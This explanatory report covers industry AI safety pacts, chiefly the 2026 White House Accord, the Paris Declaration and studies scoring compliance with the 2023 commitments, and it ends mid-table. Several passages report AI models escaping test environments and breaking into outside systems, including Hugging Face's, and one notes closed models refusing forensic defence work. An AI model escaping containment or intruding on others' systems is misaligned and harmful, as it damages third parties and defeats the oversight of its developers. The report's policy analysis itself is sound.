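# How AI developers, open-source advocates and critics respond to industry-wide AI safety pacts

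## What counts as a safety pact, and who responds to it

An AI safety pact is a public text in which several artificial intelligence companies accept shared safety commitments that the law doesn't require. Most of these companies are frontier developers, firms that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Their commitments usually concern tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and controls on models that might act outside human direction. Some pacts add outside auditors or incident reports. A government typically hosts the signing and may sign as well. A signatory is a company or government that formally signs the pact, not one that only praised the text or attended the signing.

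The pacts began in July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on tolerable risk and to hold back systems whose risks they could not reduce, according to the Canadian news outlet The Logic. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary promise of internal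 controls, independent audits and board oversight. The latest pact, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), dates from 9 November 2026 and carries the names of nine companies and nine heads of state or government.

### Three features and four borderline cases

A safety pact here means an agreement among several companies that has a public text and that no law requires them to join. It must include several companies because a pact is meant to let rivals take precautions together when each might lose customers by doing so alone. The text must be public so that outsiders can compare it with what the companies later do. Joining must be voluntary because, if a law required it, there would be little to explain about why companies joined or stayed.

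In this report, a safety pact doesn't have to be precisely worded or monitored. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the 2023 White House commitments, but those commitments still count as a pact, though perhaps a weak one.

A single company's own safety policy does not count as a pact, however strict it is, because the company can rewrite it without breaking a promise to anyone else. But pacts and company policies depend on each other. The companies at Seoul agreed to set thresholds at which risks become intolerable, and these thresholds end up in each company's own policy. If a company later loosens its thresholds, its Seoul promise becomes weaker even though the text of the pact hasn't changed.

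A letter from employees comes closer to a pact but is not one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing or timing frontier development across companies so that safeguards can keep up. The letter resembles a pact because its text is public, signing is voluntary, and the signers come from several rival firms. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. But the signers are individuals making a request to a government, and they promise nothing about what their employers will do. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. A mechanism of this kind would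 be a pact if several labs published it and committed themselves to it.

Codes of practice tied to a statute are the hardest to classify. No law obliges a company to sign the EU Code, so it passes all three tests. But the AI Act binds the company whether or not it signs, and signing changes only how it demonstrates compliance. It makes sense to count the Code as a pact, but a signatory's good behavior can't be credited entirely to the pledge, because a regulator enforces the Act.

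The chipmaker Nvidia launched a technical alliance, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July 2026 to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* says that Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, is contributing a safe file format for storing them, and that Microsoft is contributing a system that uses AI agents to search for exploitable bugs. These contributions are useful, but a company can make them without accepting any limit on its own models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the firm Exabeam, as saying that the major frontier developers need to take part and that the industry needs agreed rules on liability, the legal duty to answer for harm.

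The alliance could turn into a pact. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a draft for collecting reports of AI incidents and near misses in confidence, informing the people affected and publishing recommendations. The Linux Foundation opened the draft for comment on 4 August, but a request for comments doesn't commit any company to follow it. If several companies publicly committed to reporting their own incidents this way, the alliance would have all three features of a pact.

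### The groups that respond, and what each has at stake

Financial interests predict a fair amount of what each side argues. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) makes this point about the dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify.

Closed-model laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models without releasing the weights. They can monitor how customers use a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, so they can carry out a commitment to monitor or shut down a system. They risk falling behind a rival outside the pact that ignores it. Amodei argues that capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. The laboratories also have a commercial interest in how a pact treats open weights. According to Axios, cheap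 open models could squeeze OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins as they prepare to sell shares to the public. That interest doesn't refute the safety argument.

The same commitments are a problem for open-weight developers because copies of their models are on other people's machines. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They worry that a reasonable-sounding safety requirement could work as a ban.

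Smaller firms mostly care about cost and access. Many build products on models that someone else trained, and open weights save them the cost of training their own or paying for a frontier model. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) reported that nearly 200 startups had made a similar plea to the White House the day before the letter appeared. Safety pacts can also be a poor fit for a company's work. Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 commitments asked even companies that largely do not develop models to tighten security around model weights.

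Open-source advocates, including the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, care about the freedom to inspect and change software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) explains that the foundation joined Nvidia's alliance to give defenders more visibility and control. Advocates' favourite example is now a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Closed commercial models refused to help with the forensic work, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The incident is decent evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but it doesn't show how much attackers gain from the same models, which also matters.

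Safety organisations want to reduce the risk, but they disagree about whether pacts help. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that four civil-society groups, including LawZero and SaferAI, joined the Paris text. Others want much stronger measures. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* sets out ControlAI's demand that Canada negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI.

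Consumer and competition critics focus on the people who buy and use AI and on firms that want to enter the market. When the leading companies write standards together, these critics suspect regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Big companies make the same argument when it serves their interests. Microsoft and Meta both signed the open-weights letter, whose signers warn against leaving critical technology with a few providers.

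Governments want both safety and a national lead in AI, and a single government can favor several approaches at once. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Two months earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), US lawmakers had proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, while Trump's administration weighed sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over alleged theft of American technology.

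### Companies with more than one interest

These groups overlap, sometimes within one company. The table shows which of eight companies had put their names on the two pacts of 2026, the open-weights letter as it stood on 3 August, and Nvidia's published list of alliance partners.

| Company | White House Accord | Paris Declaration | Open-weights letter | Open Secure AI Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
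| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia sells chips to closed and open developers alike, so almost any new model is good for its business. It also publishes its own models, and it signed the Accord alongside the closed laboratories. IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* adds that Nvidia takes part in Project Glasswing, which tests Anthropic's Mythos model on cybersecurity work. Nvidia's claim that the world needs both closed and open models may well be right, but a supplier to both camps would be expected to say so.

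Meta builds open models and competes at the frontier, and its row in the table matches that of Google, which offers mostly closed ones. Something other than support for open weights may explain why Meta did not sign in Paris. The developers who signed there acknowledged the risk that users strip safeguards out of a model. They included Mistral, a French open-weight developer far smaller than the American giants, and that passage affects its business at least as directly as Meta's. A "no" in the table also doesn't prove that a developer refused to sign, since Mistral may never have had the chance to sign a text at the White House.

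### Open weights are not the same as open-source AI

Reporters often use "open source" and "open weights" interchangeably. AsiaOne reported in a headline that Nvidia and Microsoft back "open-source AI models", but the letter they signed is about open weights. Open-source AI is the stricter category because the licence, the code and information about the training data must also let others study, change and share the system.

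Mistral's Shieldstral, a safety classifier that sorts material into safe and unsafe, shows the difference between open-weight and open-source AI. Mistral released its weights on 4 August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the work, including for profit. For Shieldstral to count as open-source AI, Mistral would also have to share the code and enough about the training data for another team to study how the model came to behave as it does. Nvidia's announcement mentions neither for Shieldstral, though it says Nvidia's own Nemotron models ship with datasets and training techniques. Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, is more open, and The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, calls it "fully open".

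A pact's promise to shut a model down after release is equally hard to keep for developers who release only weights and those who release open-source AI, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. But open-source AI is better for external evaluators, the people outside a company who test its models, because they can look for the cause of a fault in the training data. With weights alone, they can only test the finished model.

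### Endorsing, signing, complying and lobbying for law

A headline that a company "backs" a safety measure could mean any of four things.

Endorsers praise a document without signing it, but they can quickly become signatories, as happened with the July letter (a piece of lobbying, not a pact). When the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he was "glad to see" the support, and Elon Musk gave it his full backing, but neither OpenAI nor Musk's SpaceX had signed. OpenAI added its name within days, and SpaceX was on the list by 3 August, so early reports that placed OpenAI outside the group were soon out of date. Attendance is a weaker sign of support than praise. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the White House for the Accord but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.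 The US Treasury Secretary took part in the Paris meeting, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported, but the United States is not a signatory.

Sources differ on who signed the Paris declaration, although it is mostly easy to establish who has signed a pact. The Dutch government's page lists nine companies and nine governments, while BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies and six governments. A Haber's list includes the Japanese firm Sakana AI, which the Dutch page lacks. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain some of the mismatch.

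Whether a company complies with a pact is much harder to see than whether it signed. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments using only what the companies themselves had disclosed, and found an average of 53%. A low score can therefore mean that a company did not act, or that it acted but did not disclose it. A company can also meet all of a pact's terms without signing it.

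Lobbying for law means asking legislators to make a duty binding, as ControlAI does. Signing a pact is not a substitute for this, and a company could promise external audits while opposing a bill that would require them. The six companies behind the Accord raise the possibility of legislation but don't ask for it in the sentence quoted by IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

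## The White House Accord and the question of binding force

The companies hint at future legislation near the end of the White House Accord, which is about 300 words long. Most of the argument over the accord is about whether the rest of the text obliges anyone to do anything.

### How the Accord came about

The first draft reportedly came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced his idea to a White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, five days before the signing. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about principles that the major AI companies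 could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win them over.

These accounts rest on several anonymous sources. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, notes that Semafor broke the story with one source and two more who confirmed it. Owen Dahlkamp and Gabby Miller of Politico then confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, and described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg probably led the drafting, but it's unclear how much the officials changed.

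Zuckerberg had opposed stronger measures earlier in the year. In May, Semafor reported that he, Musk and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off an executive order on AI. The order, which OpenAI supported, would have created some oversight of powerful new models without an official licensing regime. In August, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese article that relays Politico's reporting, Zuckerberg argued in a phone call with Trump against a proposal for an independent regulator similar to FINRA, the nonprofit body that supervises American securities brokers.

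This history helps explain why the Accord's text is short and undemanding, though it doesn't make the controls bad. The text had to suit both Zuckerberg and Amodei. Two weeks earlier, as the science magazine Nautilus recounts, Amodei had argued that regulation should require transparency and outside audits of every American frontier developer.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for his AI company xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Other guests did not sign, including Nadella, Bezos and, according to Hindustan Times, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir. AMD and Palantir presumably stayed out because the Accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models. That explains less well why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, since both build large models and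 sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. According to 24h, Nadella was among the executives whose support Huang sought, and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration six weeks later, so it evidently does not object to pacts as such. Without Microsoft and Amazon, the Accord does not cover two of the main businesses through which customers reach frontier models.

### What the text commits the companies to

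The full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI in general, so the word doesn't limit the Accord to machines smarter than people.) The signatories start from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They then describe four layers of controls and audits. Each company should:

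1. keep robust internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the job of ensuring that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
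4. name an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Each group is meant to catch what the previous one missed. Suppose an AI agent gets from a test environment onto the internet and the company's monitoring misses it. The internal team should find the gap. If it doesn't, the outside evaluator should, and the board committee should hear about it from at least one of them. Mascellino links the clause on hacking to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI reported testing incidents of their own.

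Both the internal team and the outside evaluator check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a weak test because a company could intend very little. If a company set out to monitor only one in a hundred of its agents' sessions and did so reliably, an honest evaluator could report that the monitoring works as intended. The text gives little guidance on how good the controls have to be beyond the word "robust". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies are supposed to work out standards among themselves later.

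Critics have objected to the Accord's choice of verbs as much as to its content. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the critic is a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The negotiator's team wrote agreements that required private companies to do or not do certain things. The negotiator argues that any government lawyer would strike out the Accord's phrase "we believe each company should implement", because nobody could ever prove it false.

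The sentence "Each company will hire an auditor by March" is a promise, and anyone can check in April whether the company kept it. "We believe each company should hire an auditor" reports an opinion, so it stays true even if no company hires one. The negotiator finds the word "will" in only one place in the Accord, where the companies say that they "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices, so on this reading the firmest duty in the document is to hold meetings.

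That reading is a bit too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence about the controls and audits, in which the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. That is a commitment, so a signatory that still had no outside auditor in 2029 would have broken its word. The word "should" also has an innocent explanation. The sentence about the four layers covers every company that trains frontier models, including companies that didn't sign, and the signatories can't make promises for those.

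But a company can be "committed to doing" something for a long time without doing it. Adding a date and a definition to each layer would improve the Accord more than replacing "should" with "will" throughout.

### Why critics expect it to change nothing

Nautilus reported that AI experts and commentators mocked the Accord. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of generative AI, wrote that the companies were really agreeing not to be regulated and not to give the public a voice, and then adding "Trust us". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the Accord was "deeply unimpressive" because AI firms can define safety on their own terms and the text sets no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance and privacy, noted that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and proposes no way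 to measure them.

Put together, their complaints make an argument with three premises:

1. Nobody can check a promise whose key terms have no definition.
2. A company pays no price for breaking a promise that nobody can check.
3. A promise that costs nothing to break doesn't change what a company does.

If all three are true of the Accord, it will change nothing.

Jarovsky's point about definitions holds for the internal controls. Two companies could both claim "robust" monitoring even if one reviews every action its agents take and the other only a small sample, and the text gives no basis for saying that either is wrong. According to Business Standard, an executive order that Trump signed the same day calls for a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, but that would not settle what "alignment" or "robust" means.

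Other parts of the Accord are easy to check without definitions, such as whether a company has a board committee for this purpose or an outside auditor. If a model breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, it has presumably entered a system in an unintended way. So the vague terms make it hard to accuse a company of having weak controls, though not of having none. Critics would reply that weak controls are the more likely problem, and they are probably right. A company could hire a respected auditor, give the auditor two days with one model, and truthfully announce that it had complied.

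A company that complies with the Accord in name only risks being exposed by its employees. They can see whether the internal team has any authority and whether the auditor gets to look at anything important, and some of them talk to reporters. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A similar report about a signatory in 2027 would do the company real harm, because it would also reveal a broken promise to the president, who has called the Accord "morally binding".

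Given the money involved, a week of bad headlines is unlikely to hurt an AI company more than delaying a flagship model would. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion that week at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion.

The hardest of these questions is whether nonbinding promises change conduct, because a company may do what it promised for some other reason. Wang and colleagues gave signatories of the 2023 commitments an average score of 53%, which suggests that companies do a good part of what they promise, but not that they do it because they promised. In the week of the Accord's signing, OpenAI held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of worries about safety, Nautilus reported. No pact required this, so it is evidence against the most cynical critics that a frontier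 developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product voluntarily. It also shows how easily the Accord could get credit for decisions that companies would have made anyway.

The Accord is most likely to make a difference at companies that had promised less beforehand. About two weeks before the signing, Sam Altman had already committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. That is a bigger commitment than occasional visits from an external auditor. For a signatory with no such plan, the Accord's audit clause could mean giving outsiders access they never had before.

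The CFIUS negotiator also objects that nothing in the Accord alters the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. The four layers involve monitoring, checking and fixing, but none mentions stopping a training run or holding back a release. Marcus pointed out that the slowdown Amodei had called for is missing. Even if a competent evaluator wrote a damning report and it reached the board committee, the directors would still have to decide whether to fall behind their competitors, as they would without the Accord, though they would know more about the risk. This problem is more serious than the undefined terms because better definitions wouldn't fix it.

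### What the defenders say

Zuckerberg defends the Accord as a first step, telling reporters that "this is a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". There is a decent argument for this view, since a stricter text would have lost signatories, and a pact that only the most cautious companies join does nothing about the others. The six signatories disagree about a lot. Huang rejects calls for a pause, and Zuckerberg thinks each laboratory should set its own pace, while Amodei has been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Their shared acceptance of outside auditors, even in principle, therefore has some value, although "the whole industry" is an exaggeration because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

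Amodei also called the Accord "a start", but he seems to have meant something different from Zuckerberg. He stressed that it was only a start, and AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes him as saying that how to address the risks "is still under discussion". Amodei wants the Accord to lead to law. Zuckerberg has said that more can follow, but he spent part of the year arguing against official oversight. They could both sign because "a start" leaves open what comes next. Defending the Accord as a start means predicting that more will follow, and people can judge that prediction by what the companies do afterwards.

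Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied. He said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The text partly supports him, since it opens with each company's responsibility for its own technology. But accepting responsibility is different from having to answer to someone else for failures, and under the Accord, reports go no further than the company's own board. Trump did tell reporters that he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and he suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but he didn't explain how it would operate. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major developers.

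The Accord's design is easier to defend than its wording, because it closely resembles how large companies oversee their financial reporting. Companies listed on American stock exchanges keep internal controls over that reporting and typically have internal auditors who test them. They also hire an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors receives the results. Zuckerberg's promise that boards will "independently review the reports that come from the auditors" could describe the process at any of these companies. Directors already know how to run it, and it lets people report problems without going through the chief executive. If the warnings at OpenAI had gone to a board committee with a duty to see problems fixed, executives would have found them harder to dismiss.

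The Accord lacks the shared standards and legal backing that financial audits have. Two financial auditors who look at the same books should reach similar conclusions because they work from the same accounting standards, but AI auditors have nothing comparable yet. The structure that the Accord copies failed badly without strong legal backing at the energy company Enron, which had a prestigious outside auditor and an audit committee when it collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Congress responded the next year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, set up a public body to inspect auditors and added criminal penalties.

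The backing can also come from an industry body. FINRA is a form of industry self-regulation, but it can fine brokers and expel them from the business. An AI counterpart could have done the "self-policing" that Trump praised and still punished companies that broke the rules. Zuckerberg reportedly opposed that approach a month before he drafted a model with auditors but no penalties.

### The December milestones and the CFIUS test

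On 3 December 2026, members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. They set dates for some of the steps, CNA (2026) reported, citing a White House statement. The White House listed SpaceX where the Accord had listed xAI, another of Musk's companies.

| Layer of the Accord | Milestone | Date | Wording in CNA's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
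| Internal controls | Announce a process to implement the controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" |
| Board committee | Meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

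The CFIUS negotiator's test is a useful way to judge these milestones. By law, an agreement that CFIUS makes with a company to reduce a security risk must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. This means that it reduces the risk, outsiders can tell whether the company has done its part, someone keeps watching, and the company faces consequences if it fails. The negotiator applied this standard to the September text and concluded that the Accord left all four conditions for others to create.

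The milestones help most with verification. Stan had pointed out that the Accord set no timeline, and now it has one for every layer. From 1 January 2027, a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that says no has missed a deadline it accepted. The verbs are also firmer, except in the commitment on the board committee. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January, so a company whose committee first meets in June can still say that it aimed for January. It is unfortunate that this commitment has the weakest wording, because the committee is the only layer whose members could overrule the chief executive.

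How much outsiders can verify depends on what the companies publish. They agreed to announce their process for internal controls, but CNA's report mentions no similar promise to name the auditors, describe what they may look at or release their findings. Without those details, the public will learn little about the audits beyond the fact that an auditor exists.

The order of the dates is also odd. The companies are to hire auditors by the end of December but have until the end of January to put minimum standards in place, so an auditor might start work with nothing to audit against. That could be harmless, since a new auditor needs a few weeks to prepare. It would be worse if the auditors helped write the standards and then judged whether the companies met them.

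Monitoring has improved somewhat. The board committees now have the specific task of reviewing compliance with the Accord, and the meeting suggests that the administration intends to follow up. But the directors work for the company under review, and CNA's account mentions no right for the task force to inspect anything. The task force may not want to be an inspector. At the same meeting, its members joined the companies in repeating the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be correct, but officials who issue reassurances jointly with the companies they oversee are acting more like partners than inspectors.

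There is much less to report on effectiveness. The milestones require each company to set up a team, make an appointment, hold a meeting and write a set of standards, and none of these reduces a risk unless the standards are good. The "minimum internal standards" might answer Jarovsky's complaint if the companies publish them and include definitions and measurements. They might also be six different documents that nobody outside the companies reads. In September the companies wrote that models should not access technical systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement uses "unexpected" instead. If a company knows its agents tend to probe other people's servers, the next case would be unintended but hardly unexpected. The change may be loose drafting, but an auditor would need to know which word applies.

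Enforcement hasn't changed. The milestones carry no penalty, so Weatherall's objection about consequences stands, as does the objection about commercial incentives. In fairness, no purely voluntary pact could pass this part of the test, which Congress wrote for agreements with legal force. Zuckerberg can also reasonably claim that the Accord has proved to be a start, since within ten weeks the companies had accepted deadlines that his text lacked. But both deadlines were still ahead when the White House announced them, and the administration has little leverage over a company that misses one. Companies accept conditions from CFIUS because they want to complete deals that the government can block. Trump gave the AI companies no such reason to worry, promising on the day they signed that he would "never stifle the growth" of their technology.

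## Whether signatories kept their earlier pledges

It is too early to judge whether signatories will keep the Accord, but AI companies have been signing pledges since 2023, and several groups have checked whether the companies kept the older ones.

These checks rely mostly on what companies disclose, which is an imperfect guide to whether they comply. A company might guard its model weights carefully without disclosing how, or publish a safety policy that its engineers ignore.

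### The 2023 White House commitments

The first signatories, in July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. All the companies made essentially the same commitments, which range from attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) to supporting research on problems such as climate change and cancer.

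The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could release another model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without the pledge applying to it. In September the White House extended the text to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments.

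The first reactions from academics were mostly sceptical. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*, Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley said the companies wanted to help write the test that others would grade them on. She also pointed out that they had recently cut their trust and safety teams. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wanted regulation instead, and suspected that the text was vague because the government had settled for what the companies would accept.

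Bender also thought that some of the risks in the text were fantasy, including models that copy themselves. She guessed that Nvidia and IBM had stayed out because they avoided that kind of hype, but both signed two months later. A related concern in the text, about what models do when they can use tools, looks much less fanciful since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### How researchers turned the commitments into scores

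Wang and colleagues used the wording of the text to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got one point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the commitments, and zero otherwise.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two agreed on 363, or about 76%. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so this is weaker agreement than it sounds. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments, which seems right, since it's hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy".

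OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), compared with an average of 53%. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps promote them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to secure model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, though it ranks last either way. The difference comes entirely from Palantir. The paper's text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points for weight security, but its tables show full marks.

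Under this method, Adobe, which makes the image generator Firefly, earned 11 of 30 points, or 37%. The averages below come from the tables, so they use the higher figure for weight security.

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | Adobe's points | What earned them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-team models | 35% | 0 of 3 | |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 1 of 4 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
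| Secure model weights | 23% | 0 of 3 | |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 1 of 2 | A bug bounty that covers Firefly |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | 4 of 4 | Content labels, a tool to verify them and work on industry standards |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 3 of 7 | Pages on Firefly's capabilities, limitations and prohibited uses |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 1 of 4 | Tools that block known child abuse images |
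| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 1 of 3 | AI training for students |

### What a zero means

Adobe scored nineteen zeros. For ten of them, including all three on weight security, the researchers found no relevant evidence. Adobe may have excellent controls on who can copy Firefly's weights, but it never promised to publish details of those controls. Only the commitment on public reporting required publication, and a company has decent reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company earned each of the security points, so it must be possible to say something useful without helping an attacker.

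The other nine zeros involve judgement. Adobe red-teams Firefly internally, but the researchers gave it no point because it didn't clearly say which risks the testers looked for. Adobe also publishes research on fairness, but the researchers decided that this was not safety research. A more lenient scorer could have given Adobe several more points on the same evidence.

A point can also be misleading. Every company got one for belonging to an information-sharing forum just by being a member of the same consortium. The researchers also credited helpful steps without subtracting for contradictory ones. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

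The rubric also fits some companies badly. To earn the point for covering the full range of risks, Adobe would have needed to test whether an image generator helps people build biological weapons, controls physical equipment or copies itself. The rubric fits application firms even worse, since they may have no weights to protect. The researchers made an allowance for watermarking by automatically giving full marks to companies without audio or image models. Cohere, whose main models produce only text, got four of its 13 points this way. Without those four indicators, its score would drop from 43% to 35%.

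The poor fit comes partly from the pact itself, because the companies all signed the same text and the rubric follows it closely. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for particular roles in the industry. A 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse already did this, with different duties for Meta and Microsoft. The 2023 scores are weak evidence of bad faith by application firms.

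### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks they promised

The pledge from the Seoul summit of May 2024 is easier to check because it asked each company to publish a document, a safety framework setting out its limits on risk, by a set date. MLex reported that the framework would also explain how the company assessed risks and when it might not deploy a model. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness might increase the risks, according to DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024). That exception is sensible, but here too it makes it hard to tell why a company has not disclosed something.

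The first sixteen signatories came from a wider range of countries than the White House group. They included the French open-weight developer Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025. The frameworks were due three days later.

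METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of which developers have published safety policies. The table is based on that list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
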